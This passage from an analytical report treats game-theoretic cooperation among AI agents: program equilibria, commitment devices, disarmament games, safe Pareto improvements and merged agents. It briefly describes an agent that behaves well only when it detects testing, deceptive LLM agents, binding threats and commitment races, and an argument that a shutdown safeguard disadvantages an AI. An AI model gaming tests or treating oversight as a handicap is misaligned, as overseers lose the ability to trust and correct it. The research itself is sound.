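Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 1/5. A's program has a 20% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs B's program, which again has a 20% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs A's program, and so on. The chain has about a 1% chance of lasting more than 20 runs. When it ends, the last program cooperates, and every earlier program in the chain copies that action.

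The immediate cooperation gives a defector a chance to exploit the program. A player that always defects gets 3 + 3k with probability ε and 1 the rest of the time. It does no better than cooperating if

ε(3 + 3k) + (1 − ε) ≤ 2, which simplifies to ε ≤ 1/(2 + 3k).

| Sensitivity k | Largest ε that sustains cooperation | Average number of program runs in each chain at that ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
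| 1 | 1/5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 8 |

These averages match the 2, 5 and 8 rounds that players had to expect in the repeated dilemma. Oesterheld compared his program to tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The chain of simulations works like a repeated game inside a single decision, where ε is the chance that the game ends after each round. Fear of relative gains increases the amount of simulation needed for cooperation, just as it increased the patience needed in the repeated dilemma.

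A has to choose its ε according to B's sensitivity, because A needs to deter B. If A assumes k = 0 and chooses 1/2, but B's k is 1, B can get 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 by always defecting. A could choose ε = 1/100 to be safe, which would deter a partner with k as high as 32, but the chain would then last 100 runs on average. A smaller ε also protects A from programs that always defect. At k = 1, A values a match with such a program at 0.2 if ε is 1/5 and at 0.96 if ε is 1/100, compared with 1 for mutual defection.

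Developers do not all have to choose the same approach. Oesterheld proved in 2022 that his program cooperates with DupocBot and, for suitable settings, with two other proof-based programs. None of them cooperates with the program that accepts only exact copies. Simulation also works on programs too opaque to prove anything about, such as large neural networks.

With three players, each program may have to run two others. At ε = 1/5, each run would start 1.6 more on average, so the simulations could multiply without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which determines how many layers of simulation they run. It also proves that without this shared randomness, simulating programs cannot sustain some outcomes that other kinds of programs can.

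### Deals that one side would rather refuse

So far, mutual cooperation has given both players the same payoff. When the payoffs are unequal, reading source code cannot sustain a deal that one side values less than no deal. Tennenholtz proved that programs, like the disclosure devices described earlier, can sustain any reachable payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure if the others punished it. They cannot sustain payoffs below this minimum, because a player who got less would switch to a program that secured it.

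In the earlier example, mutual cooperation brings A 2 and B 3. At k = 2, A values this outcome at 0 but can secure 1 by always defecting, so no pair of programs makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. B's source code could prove to A that B will cooperate, but A objects to B's larger gain from mutual cooperation.

When the benefits are hard to divide, the programs could also balance gains by randomizing. Suppose A gets 2 and B gets 3 when both cooperate, and A gets 3 and B gets 0 when only A defects. If B always cooperates and A cooperates with probability 0.75, A's expected payoff is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25, and B's is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. The expected gap is zero, so both prefer this deal to mutual defection at any finite k. Each program can check that the other will follow the agreed probabilities, and defect if it won't.

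Reading B's source code helps A more if A fears coercion than if A simply dislikes being behind. In Powell's setting, A and B each hold 5 units. A deal would give A 2 more and B 5 more, but it would also make it profitable for B to attack. Suppose the programs control both the deal and the decision to attack. A can then submit a program that accepts the deal only if B's program will never attack. B does best to submit such a peaceful program, since it ends up with 10 units instead of the 5 it has without the deal, and A ends up with 7. This works only if the code A reads still controls B after B has pulled ahead.

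### Choosing among many equilibria

At k = 2, programs can sustain any probability of A's cooperation from about 64% to 89%, not just 75%. A prefers the low end and B the high end. If A's program accepts only 65% and B's accepts only 85%, neither cooperates. Reading code helps the players enforce an agreement but does not determine which one to make, so they face the same dispute over shares as before.

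Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium in the symmetric dilemma, because if A submits a program that always defects, B can do no better than defect. Duclaux and colleagues examined a library of eight programs in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They found 21 equilibria, including ones in which players choose programs at random. These fell into three groups: in one, both players always cooperated; in another, both always defected; and in the third, both cooperated 11/18 of the time. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players chose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

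In simulations where more successful programs become more common, every sampled population ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of those using a larger library of ten programs. This suggests that agents may find the good equilibria if they can revise their programs many times. Two rivals that submit programs only once, with high stakes, would not have that chance. The simulations also used payoffs with k = 0, and a positive k would make it more rewarding to exploit the unconditional cooperators in the library.

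### How well agents need to read each other

In this section's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 + 3k, whatever the other player does. The other player's cooperation is worth 2 + 3k to it. A player therefore has a reason to cooperate only if doing so raises the chance that the other cooperates by at least

(1 + 3k)/(2 + 3k),

which is also the chance of another round that cooperation needed in the repeated dilemma (80% at k = 1, for example). DupocBot passes this test at any finite k because it never cooperates with a defector. Oesterheld's program responds with a strength of 1 − ε, which is why ε has to shrink as k grows.

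This threshold also appears in a model of agents that learn. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replaced each program with an adjustable number. Raising a player's number makes that player more likely to cooperate and, through a coupling γ, the other player too. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own number to increase its own payoff. Todorov and colleagues proved that players who start near the midpoint, where each cooperates half the time, move towards cooperation if γ is above a certain value and towards defection below it. With gains-wary payoffs in this section's dilemma, that value is (1 + 3k)/(2 + 3k).

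Players in this basic model cannot choose γ, so their responsiveness to each other is built in. Todorov and colleagues also tested small neural networks that learned how strongly to respond. Networks that started with a coupling above the threshold learned to cooperate, but those that started with no coupling did not do so reliably. Selfish learning may therefore fail to produce cooperation even when cooperation would benefit both sides. A higher k makes the threshold harder to reach.

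The formula also gives the accuracy with which an agent must read code. Suppose A cooperates whenever it judges B's program cooperative, and it judges correctly with probability q. If B switches from a cooperative program to a defecting one, the chance that A cooperates falls from q to 1 − q. To deter the switch, A must be right at least 75% of the time if B's k is 0, 90% if it is 1, and about 94% if it is 2.

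Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well language models can judge such programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. To keep the models from relying on descriptions, they removed the comments and replaced the names of the strategies. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and still 84% when scrambled text replaced all the other names as well.

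If that 88% accuracy carried over to the dilemma above, it would deter a partner with a k of up to about 0.72, but not one with a k of 1. Newer models can probably read code more accurately. However, an agent that wanted to exploit its partner would try to fool a reader, and these strategies were not written to do that.

### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested agents based on Kimi-K2, a language model from China. Each run had ten stages, and in every stage each agent wrote a Python program to play ten rounds of a game against its opponent's program. The programs could read each other's code, and after the first stage the agents could also study the programs their opponents had used in the previous stage. There were three kinds of agent. One was told to maximise its payoff, another to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and the third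 to use deception where it helped. The experiment repeated each pairing ten times.

The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains a point by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses two points when its opponent takes one.

The selfish (purely payoff-maximising) and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate competition between the three kinds of agent. In the Coin Game, the selfish agents took over from every starting point. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population was stable, but so was an all-deceptive one.

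These results are weaker evidence for program equilibrium than they first appear. The programs relied on reading each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterward. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler over time, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat, which needs only the other player's past moves. Since each program played ten rounds, ordinary reciprocity can explain much of the cooperation. A single-round game would more clearly test whether the agents can cooperate by reading code.

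The experiment did not test for relative-gains fear either, because all the agents were instructed to maximise their own payoffs. The Coin Game could test for it if the rules were changed so that taking an opponent's coin earned a player nothing. An agent with k = 0 would then have no direct reason to take one, while an agent with a positive k would value the opponent's loss of two points at 2k.

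### When an agent can hide what it will do

Agents may not be able to read all of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program a list of possible opponents with probabilities instead of the opponent's actual code. A program cooperated if it assigned enough probability, a threshold they called its caution, to opponents with which it would have cooperated. They measured transparency from 0, where a program learned nothing about which opponent it faced, to 1, where it knew exactly.

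Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. In the version where programs that behaved alike were hard to tell apart, programs with a caution of 0.8 had no cooperative equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 one existed and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These thresholds assume one answer to an open question about the length of certain proofs. Under the other answer, cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but not at a single threshold. Gains-wary agents would probably need more transparency than agents with k = 0, because being exploited is worse for them, which gives them a reason to be more cautious.

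Partial information about a program does not help if it does not reveal what the program will do. Suppose that for every program A might submit, it could submit another that looks the same to B but takes whatever action A prefers. Duclaux and colleagues proved that A's action in any equilibrium must then be its best reply to B's action. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that A defects. If A had planned to cooperate, it could switch to a defecting program that looks the same, and B would still cooperate, so A would gain 1 + 3k. Mutual cooperation is ruled out if even one player has this ability, even if the other is completely transparent. If both have it, reading each other's programs adds no equilibrium outcomes to those of the ordinary game.

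Duclaux and colleagues give the example of an agent that its partner knows only through tests. If the agent can tell when it is being tested, it can cooperate in every test and then defect in the real interaction. More tests would help only if the agent could no longer tell the difference.

A transparent agent can avoid exploitation by refusing to cooperate with any agent it cannot read, as DupocBot does when it finds no proof that its partner will cooperate. But it then gives up the benefits of cooperating with every opaque partner, including honest ones. If it cooperates anyway and its partner defects, it falls 3 units behind.

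Letting others read its source code can reveal the least an agent will accept in a negotiation, as other kinds of disclosure can, but it also lets the agent make a credible demand. Suppose A and B are dividing 7 units and both have k = 1, so each would accept anything above 2.33. A could submit a program that refuses anything below 4.6. If B can see that the program will not back down, B does best to accept the remaining 2.4, which it values at 2.4 − (4.6 − 2.4) = 0.2. An agent with hidden code could make the same demand, but its partner would have more reason to suspect a bluff.

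## Making conditional promises binding

If A reads B's program, A learns what B intends now, but not whether B can change its mind later. A line of code that rules out attacking A gives little protection if B can install a different program once it is ahead. Program games leave out this problem because they assume that nobody can replace a program after submitting it, but in practice something has to prevent replacement.

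A binding promise not to exploit a future lead would remove the cause of many relative-gains fears. In Powell's setting, where a lead lets B attack, such a promise from B would let A accept the deal that favors B without a side payment or any measurement of B's strength.

### When one side is getting stronger

Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 1 in each of five periods. They can divide it each time, or either can start a fight, which lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 and gives the winner all the remaining prizes. B's chance of winning a fight is 0.5 in the first period, but A is growing stronger, so B's chance is only 0.2 from the second period on.

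An attack now is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.4 to B. If B waits, it can expect only 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a later fight, so A will need to offer it a total of only 0.7 from the last four prizes. Even if A gives up the whole first prize, B gets no more than 1.7.

| What happens | B gets | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks now | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| B waits, and A has made no binding promise | at most 1.7 | at least 3.3 |
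| A and B are bound to equal shares | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both sides prefer equal shares to fighting now, and each gains the same 0.1 by sharing, so they would agree to share at any finite k. But in the second period, A can take 3.3 of the four remaining prizes instead of 2. B foresees this and attacks. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and A would also be better off if it could bind itself to equal shares.

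A does not have to bind itself to equal shares. If A gives B the first prize immediately, B needs another 1.4 to do as well as it would by attacking. A can provide this by promising B 0.35 in each later period, twice the minimum of 0.175 that A could otherwise offer.

### Promises that depend on each other

B also has something to promise, because A will not want to bind itself if B might attack anyway. Each side therefore prefers a conditional commitment, a binding promise that applies only if the other side makes one too. Legal contracts work this way, since neither party is bound until both sign.

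Conditional promises can contradict each other if their conditions are carelessly chosen. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The paper's solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. In another example, a divorcing couple choose lawyers. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive with everyone else. Every pairing has a definite outcome, and it is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, who cooperate.

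Kalai and colleagues proved that in any two-player game with finitely many actions, a suitable set of commitment devices can sustain every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure if the other punished it. The devices are voluntary, since a player can ignore them and play the original game. The result covers more payoffs than Tennenholtz's theorem for programs because the players can also run a joint lottery.

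The lottery matters in a game where two players each choose to fight or give way. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both give way. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. Programs that randomise independently can give each player at most 3.125 on average, but a joint lottery over who gives way gives each an average of 5. The players can run this lottery without a referee. They agree that A gives way if their numbers match and B gives way if they don't, and then each seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope. A player that picks its number at random has an even chance of being the one to fight, whichever number the other picks.

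The theorem also allows lopsided outcomes, such as 8 for one player and 2 for the other, but fear of relative gains rules many of them out. When the players divide the 10 units, each must get at least 2 at k = 0, 4 at k = 1 and 4.4 at k = 2. The lottery is acceptable at any finite k because its expected gap is zero, yet it leaves one side with everything. An agent that fears coercion should therefore insist on a further promise that the winner will not use the prize against it.

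All this assumes that each side can see the other's device and that the device settles everything at once. Kalai and colleagues thought a full theory should also cover commitments that are only partly visible and that grow over time.

### Giving up options in small steps

In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) studied commitments that grow over time. The players take turns permanently giving up options, and either can stop at any point and play the game that remains.

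In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Each player also has a "painful" option, which gives both players 0.5 if the other defects. If the row player gives up the option to defect but the column player keeps it and defects, the row player's best reply is the painful option, and both get 0.5. The column player does better to give up defecting too, after which both cooperate and get 3 each.

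Without the painful option, the player who gives up defecting first is defenceless. Deng and Conitzer therefore have the players give up defection gradually, taking turns to lower a cap on their own probability of defecting. The cap could also represent the share of its resources that a player can use in an attack. They proved that, for any feasible payoffs above what each player could secure alone, such steps can give both players at least that much.

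In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) suggest that this suits AI agents, which could take turns committing to lines of code. They stress that each side must be able to verify one step before taking the next. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, Conitzer gives an example with the same payoffs as the first prisoner's dilemma in this report. Each new line makes an agent cooperate with 40% probability before it reaches the next line. If one agent adds a line and the other refuses to follow, the second gets at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. It would get 2 from full cooperation, so it continues.

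A gains-wary agent might stop. By refusing, it also gets 1.2 more than its partner, so at k = 1 it values the result at 3. In general, if an agent's own cap is p and its partner's is q, it values stopping at

2 + (1 + 3k)p − (2 + 3k)q.

This must not exceed 2, the value of full cooperation. The partner therefore cannot lower its cap below (1 + 3k)/(2 + 3k) of the agent's cap, the same fraction that set the required patience in the repeated dilemma. Steps of 40% work only if k is at most 1/6.

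| Sensitivity k | Largest safe first cut | Cuts needed to bring both caps to 1% or less | Lead of an agent that refuses to follow the first cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 20% | 22 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 36 | 0.375 |

Two agents that take turns making cuts cannot stay exactly level, because one always moves first. Smaller cuts shrink the temporary lead but make the process slower, and no cut is small enough to be safe if even a tiny lead decides who wins a fight. Simultaneous cuts would avoid the lead, but each agent would need a conditional commitment to be sure that the other was cutting too.

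Another difficulty is that if both agents know which cut is the last, the agent that should make it has no reason to. Its partner, knowing this, has no reason to make the cut before that, and so on back to the first. Deng and Conitzer suggest ending disarmament at random, with a small probability after each step, so that neither agent ever knows it is making the last cut.

Real disarmament usually removes resources, such as missiles or processors. Deng and Conitzer (2018), in *Disarmament Games with Resources*, note that giving up a resource rules out every strategy that uses it. They proved that several versions of the problem of finding a good sequence of removals are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Two agents could therefore miss a safe path to disarmament even if one exists.

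### What could do the binding

None of these models explains how an agent can make a commitment that it cannot undo. The agent could delegate the decision to a simple program that it cannot edit. In the example with five prizes, A could let such a program divide the prizes. But A might find a way to replace the code, train a successor that never made the promise, or act through copies that the program does not control.

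Binding the resources that an attack would need is therefore safer than binding one version of an agent. In Powell's setting, B expects 5 units from leaving A alone. If B attacks, it loses 1 unit in the fighting and the winner takes 10, so B attacks only if its chance of winning exceeds 60%. Suppose B has 400 processors and A has 100, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the processors that are free to fight. A fixed program that controls 250 of B's processors is then enough to prevent an attack, because B's chance is at most 60% whatever copies or successors it runs on the other 150. The program must control one more processor for each one that B has hidden.

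Tamper-resistant hardware could stop B from replacing the program. A chip can be built to run only software that carries an approved digital signature and to report which program it is running. If any change needs signatures from both A and B, B cannot make one alone. The chip needs protection from physical attack, design flaws, and a manufacturer that keeps a master key. Even a secure chip does not constrain successors that run on ordinary chips elsewhere. The promise also matters most after B has become more capable, which is when B will be best at defeating the chip's protections.

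An agent that posts collateral can still break its promise, but it loses the collateral if it does. In the example with five prizes, A gains 1.3 if it abandons equal shares at the start of the second period. A will keep its promise if a third party holds slightly more than 1.3 of A's wealth and will give it to B after a breach. A's gain from breaking the promise falls by 0.3 each period, so the third party can return the collateral in stages. The same amount works for any k if B receives it in a form that counts as power. If the third party destroys the collateral instead, B does not recover its loss, so at k = 1 the collateral must exceed 1.95.

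The holder of the collateral must be able to resist A even after A has grown stronger, and must not be open to bribes from A. The threat also fails if A can pass its power to a successor that has no use for the collateral. Someone must also decide whether A broke the promise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, argue that almost any kind of outside enforcement requires promises that an observer can check afterwards. An observer can check a promise to hand over half of every prize, but a promise "not to exploit a lead" is too vague to check.

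Smart contracts could remove the need to trust a person with the collateral. They are programs that move money when certain conditions hold, and they run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. They work best when the promise is a payment. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Each fund values a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. If they act separately, each cleans up its own town and gets 30,000 units. If a contract sends both donations to global warming charities only when both funds have paid in, each gets 40,000.

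A promise not to attack is harder to automate, because the contract cannot detect an attack and must rely on someone's report. The contract needs protection from false reports, errors in its code, and anyone who gains control of the ledger. It also binds only the money that the parties put into it, so an unbound copy of an agent with its own account could carry on as before.

### Racing to commit

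The ability to make binding promises also lets an agent make binding demands. Kokotajlo (2019) warned in *The Commitment Races problem* that this ability may lead agents to commit too early. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do so at once, they crash. Both agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies, with slightly different ideas of what counts as a reasonable request. When they meet years later, neither can back down, and they go to war.

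Fear of relative gains makes a race to commit much worse. Suppose two agents are dividing 7 units, and each can bind itself to demand 4.6 before it sees what the other has done. If neither does, they split the units equally. If one does, the other accepts the remaining 2.4. If both do, they get nothing. When the agents give relative gains no weight (k = 0), an agent gains by committing only if it thinks the other is less than 31% likely to have committed. At k = 1 this limit rises to 94%, because the agent gains more from a lead and has less to lose from a breakdown. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, the talks fail about 10% of the time at k = 0 and 89% of the time at k = 1.

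The same tools can support threats. An agent might bind itself to damage its rival unless the rival pays, even if carrying out the threat would hurt both. The rival could bind itself never to pay, but this prevents the threat only if the threatener learns of it in time.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argued that this may not hold for AI agents, because they could make drastic commitments just by altering their code, and some might be hard to retaliate against or care little about their reputation. His argument shows an incentive to rush into commitments but doesn't establish how often agents would act on it, and he said he was not certain the problem was a big one.

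Readable code makes aggressive demands more credible, but it may also let agents verify cooperative commitments, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes. Even conditional commitments can conflict. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their users. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's user and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant expects the other to yield to a firm demand, the first submits "always slot 1", the second submits "always slot 2", and the meeting doesn't happen.

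A waiting period before commitments took effect would give both sides a chance to notice that their commitments clash. But each might then wait for the other to withdraw.

### Making a clash less costly

Agents can limit the damage from a conflict without agreeing on who should win. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that makes nobody worse off and somebody better off, however the players would have played the original. In the paper's version, the players change the instructions they give to representatives who play for them.

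Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how players could do this themselves in a game of Chicken. Each player writes down "dare" or "swerve", and a binding rule turns what they wrote into real actions and payments:

| What the players write | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
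| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash 5/12 of the time and swerve otherwise. The other improvements come from player 2's option to concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this option on its own. If only player 1 writes "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3.

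The rule moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so the incentives keep the same structure. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players will therefore write down what they would have done in the original game. If so, the rule leaves neither player worse off in any outcome, and the players can adopt it even if both expect to win.

That guarantee fails for gains-wary agents, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld did not consider. The rule cuts a lone darer's lead from 4 to 2. At k = 1, this lowers the value of winning from 5 + 4 = 9 to 5 + 2 = 7, so an agent that expects to win will refuse the rule. A rule that leaves the winner a larger lead cannot raise the crash payoff as much. Among rules that treat the two players alike, the best possible crash payoff is −2 at k = 0, −6 at k = 1 and −6.8 at k = 2. It never falls below −8, because the players can always add 1 to every payoff, which leaves the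 gaps unchanged.

Some of their other schemes suit such agents better than others. In a version of Chicken where player 1 gets 6 for daring alone and player 2 gets 5, their best rule raises player 1's payoffs and leaves player 2's unchanged, so player 2 would object at any k above zero.

A scheme with an outside bettor avoids this problem. In the symmetric game without the option to concede, the players promise that if both write "dare", they will avoid the crash and pay 24 to whoever holds a certain security. This leaves each with −9, as a crash would. They sell the security in advance and split the price equally, so each gains the same amount in every outcome, whatever its k. If the buyer expects the players to randomise as they would in equilibrium, the security is worth 2/3 at k = 0, where each dares one time in six, and 6 at k = 1, where each dares half the time. The players can therefore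 earn more from the sale when fear makes them clash more often. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that the players must not commit to a strategy before the sale and that the buyer must have no influence on how they play.

DiGiovanni and colleagues reach a similar result with programs that can renegotiate. Each program contains a default demand and an improvement it would accept if the defaults clash. If both programs specify the same improvement, they adopt it. The two assistants could keep their demands for slots 1 and 2 but agree to fall back on slot 3, which gives each user 1 instead of nothing and leaves no gap between them. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that if agents believe nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, each can expect at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. This guarantee may be modest, and in this example each user gets 1 but could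 have had 3.

Threats call for a slightly different remedy, called a surrogate goal. An agent adopts a new goal, such as preventing the destruction of a worthless object, and gives in to threats against the object as readily as to threats against what it already values. A threatener then has no reason to prefer the more harmful threat, and if it destroys the object instead, little is lost. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, and his later work on safe Pareto improvements grew out of it.

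These remedies make a clash less harmful but themselves depend on binding commitments, since a player that has written "swerve" must not be able to dare anyway. The players also have to choose among many possible improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and found that allowing payments made improvements much more common but tended to make it harder to agree on one. An agent that expects a clash to do less harm may also make a bolder demand. The remedies are unavailable to an agent that has already bound itself to reject any compromise. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan for testing whether current AI models behave or reason in ways that would rule such improvements out.

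## Merging into one agent with a joint utility function

In a merger, a single agent replaces two agents and pursues an agreed combination of their goals. If the two instead stay separate and make a binding promise, one of them may later look for a way around it.

In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, Dai (2008) began with two companies choosing whether to trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce their contracts and forgo some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company must monitor managers and employees who pursue their own interests. Dai argued that two AIs could merge without needing this monitoring. They could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical scores for how much each of them wants each outcome), then hand over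 all their information and assets to it. Each would need to check the new AI only once, during its construction, which Dai thought much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running. He suggested that any society of AIs might keep merging voluntarily until one was left.

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, discussed the idea from 2009 on. Dai returned to it in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people should try to carry present-day laws into an era of powerful AIs. Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve those laws. He also thought that one safeguard, letting people shut an AI down or alter it, might put that AI at a disadvantage against AIs that merge freely,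 because it could hardly merge with an AI that lacks the safeguard.

### Why the merged agent would maximise a weighted sum

Suppose the merged agent can choose among three plans. For each plan, it multiplies A's gain by a weight w and B's by 1 − w, then adds the two. It picks the plan with the highest total.

| Plan | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8w |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
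| 3 | 2 | 10 | 10 − 8w |

It picks plan 1 if w is above 5/8, plan 3 if w is below 3/8, and plan 2 in between.

When the parties share the same beliefs, an efficient agent must follow this rule. An agent is efficient if no other way of acting would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities for some pair of weights. Each reachable pair of expected gains can be plotted as a point, with A's gain on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. The agent can choose randomly between any two plans, so it can also reach every point on the straight line between them, which makes the set of reachable points convex. One can therefore draw a straight line through any efficient point that keeps the whole set on one side, and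 the slope of that line gives the weights. *A fungibility theorem* presents a similar result under the name of Stuart Armstrong's theorem, after an AI researcher.

The weights act as an exchange rate between the two parties' gains. If a merged agent makes one trade in which A loses 3 units so that B gains 1, and another in which B loses 3 so that A gains 1, both parties end up 2 units worse off than if it had made neither. An agent with fixed weights avoids this waste because it applies the same rate to every decision.

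### Setting the weights

An efficient merger can still be unfair. As Critch points out, an agent that serves only A is efficient, but B would never agree to it. The parties therefore have to bargain over how much weight the joint utility function gives each of them.

The agents first need a common unit of utility. If agent A multiplies all its utilities by ten, its own choices stay the same, but its goals count ten times as much in the joint sum. The agents could score no merger as 0 and each agent's best possible outcome as 1, but each would then have a reason to misdescribe its best outcome.

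The bargain also depends on what each side could get alone. In the example with three plans, suppose A could get 8 without merging and B could get 1. A would then refuse plan 2, which gives it only 7. Both would accept plan 1. They would also accept a one-third chance of plan 1 and a two-thirds chance of plan 2, which gives A 8 and B about 5.3 on average.

No weight guarantees that the merged agent will choose that lottery. At w = 5/8, plans 1 and 2 tie at 7, so the merged agent might choose plan 2, which A would have refused. Critch lists this among the unsolved problems of his approach and suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly so that ties don't arise.

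### Ties and lotteries over weights

In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) described a case in which a plain weighted sum of two AIs' utilities fails. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each has a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if, for instance, they split the universe evenly or fight a ruinous war.

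If the joint utility function weighted both goals equally, the merged agent would work only on the goal more likely to succeed. If paperclips would succeed 80% of the time and staples 78%, it would never make staples. The staple AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. It would agree only if it had a nearly even chance of getting its way. But an agent that follows standard decision theory never strictly prefers a coin toss between two outcomes to both of those outcomes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be able to agree only on a successor that was irrational by that standard.

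Participants in later LessWrong discussions suggested tossing the coin before the merged agent starts work. The parties bargain over a set of possible weights and their probabilities, and the agent draws one pair of weights and keeps it. If it is equally likely to draw 60/40 and 40/60, it has a 50% chance of making paperclips and a 50% chance of making staples. The paperclip AI then has a 40% chance of success and the staple AI 39%. After the draw, the agent simply maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities.

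The AIs should hand over their assets before the draw, since the loser would otherwise have every reason to keep its own.

Benefits that can be split in any proportion cause the same difficulty. If A and B merge to share 7 units, and each values every unit equally, a merged agent that weights them equally is indifferent between all splits. If it puts 51% of the weight on A, it gives A all 7. No weighting makes it prefer a split of 4 to 3, so the parties must specify the split separately or draw lots. At k = 1, both would accept a lottery that gives A everything with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, the same limits that applied to A's share when they divided the units directly.

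### What a relative-gains fear does to the sum

Now let both agents have Grieco's utilities with the same k. A's utility is (1 + k)V − kW and B's is (1 + k)W − kV, where V is A's gain and W is B's. With weight w on A, the merged agent maximises

[w(1 + 2k) − k]V + [(1 − w)(1 + 2k) − k]W.

At w = 1/2, both brackets equal 1/2 and the relative terms cancel. The merged agent then maximises the total gain, as it would if neither party had minded being behind.

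With unequal weights, fear multiplies the imbalance by 1 + 2k. These are the weights that the merged agent actually puts on each side's gain if the parties agree on 60% for A:

| k | Weight on A's gain | Weight on B's gain | Agreed weight on A above which B's gain counts negatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | none |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3/5 |
| 4 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 5/9 |

If the weight on B's gain is negative, the merged agent would want to reduce B's holdings. At k = 1 and an agreed weight of 70% on A, the agent puts a weight of 1.1 on A's gain and −0.1 on B's, so it would give up 1 unit of A's gain to destroy more than 11 units of B's. B would refuse to join an agent that started with a negative weight on B's gain.

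Equal weights don't guarantee equal treatment if one side is more fearful. With k = 4 for A and k = 1 for B, a joint utility function with equal weights multiplies A's gain by 2 and B's by −1. To make both gains count equally, the parties would need to lower A's weight to 1/4, which they can calculate only if they know both values of k. A therefore has a reason to exaggerate its fear, as it did when negotiating over a split.

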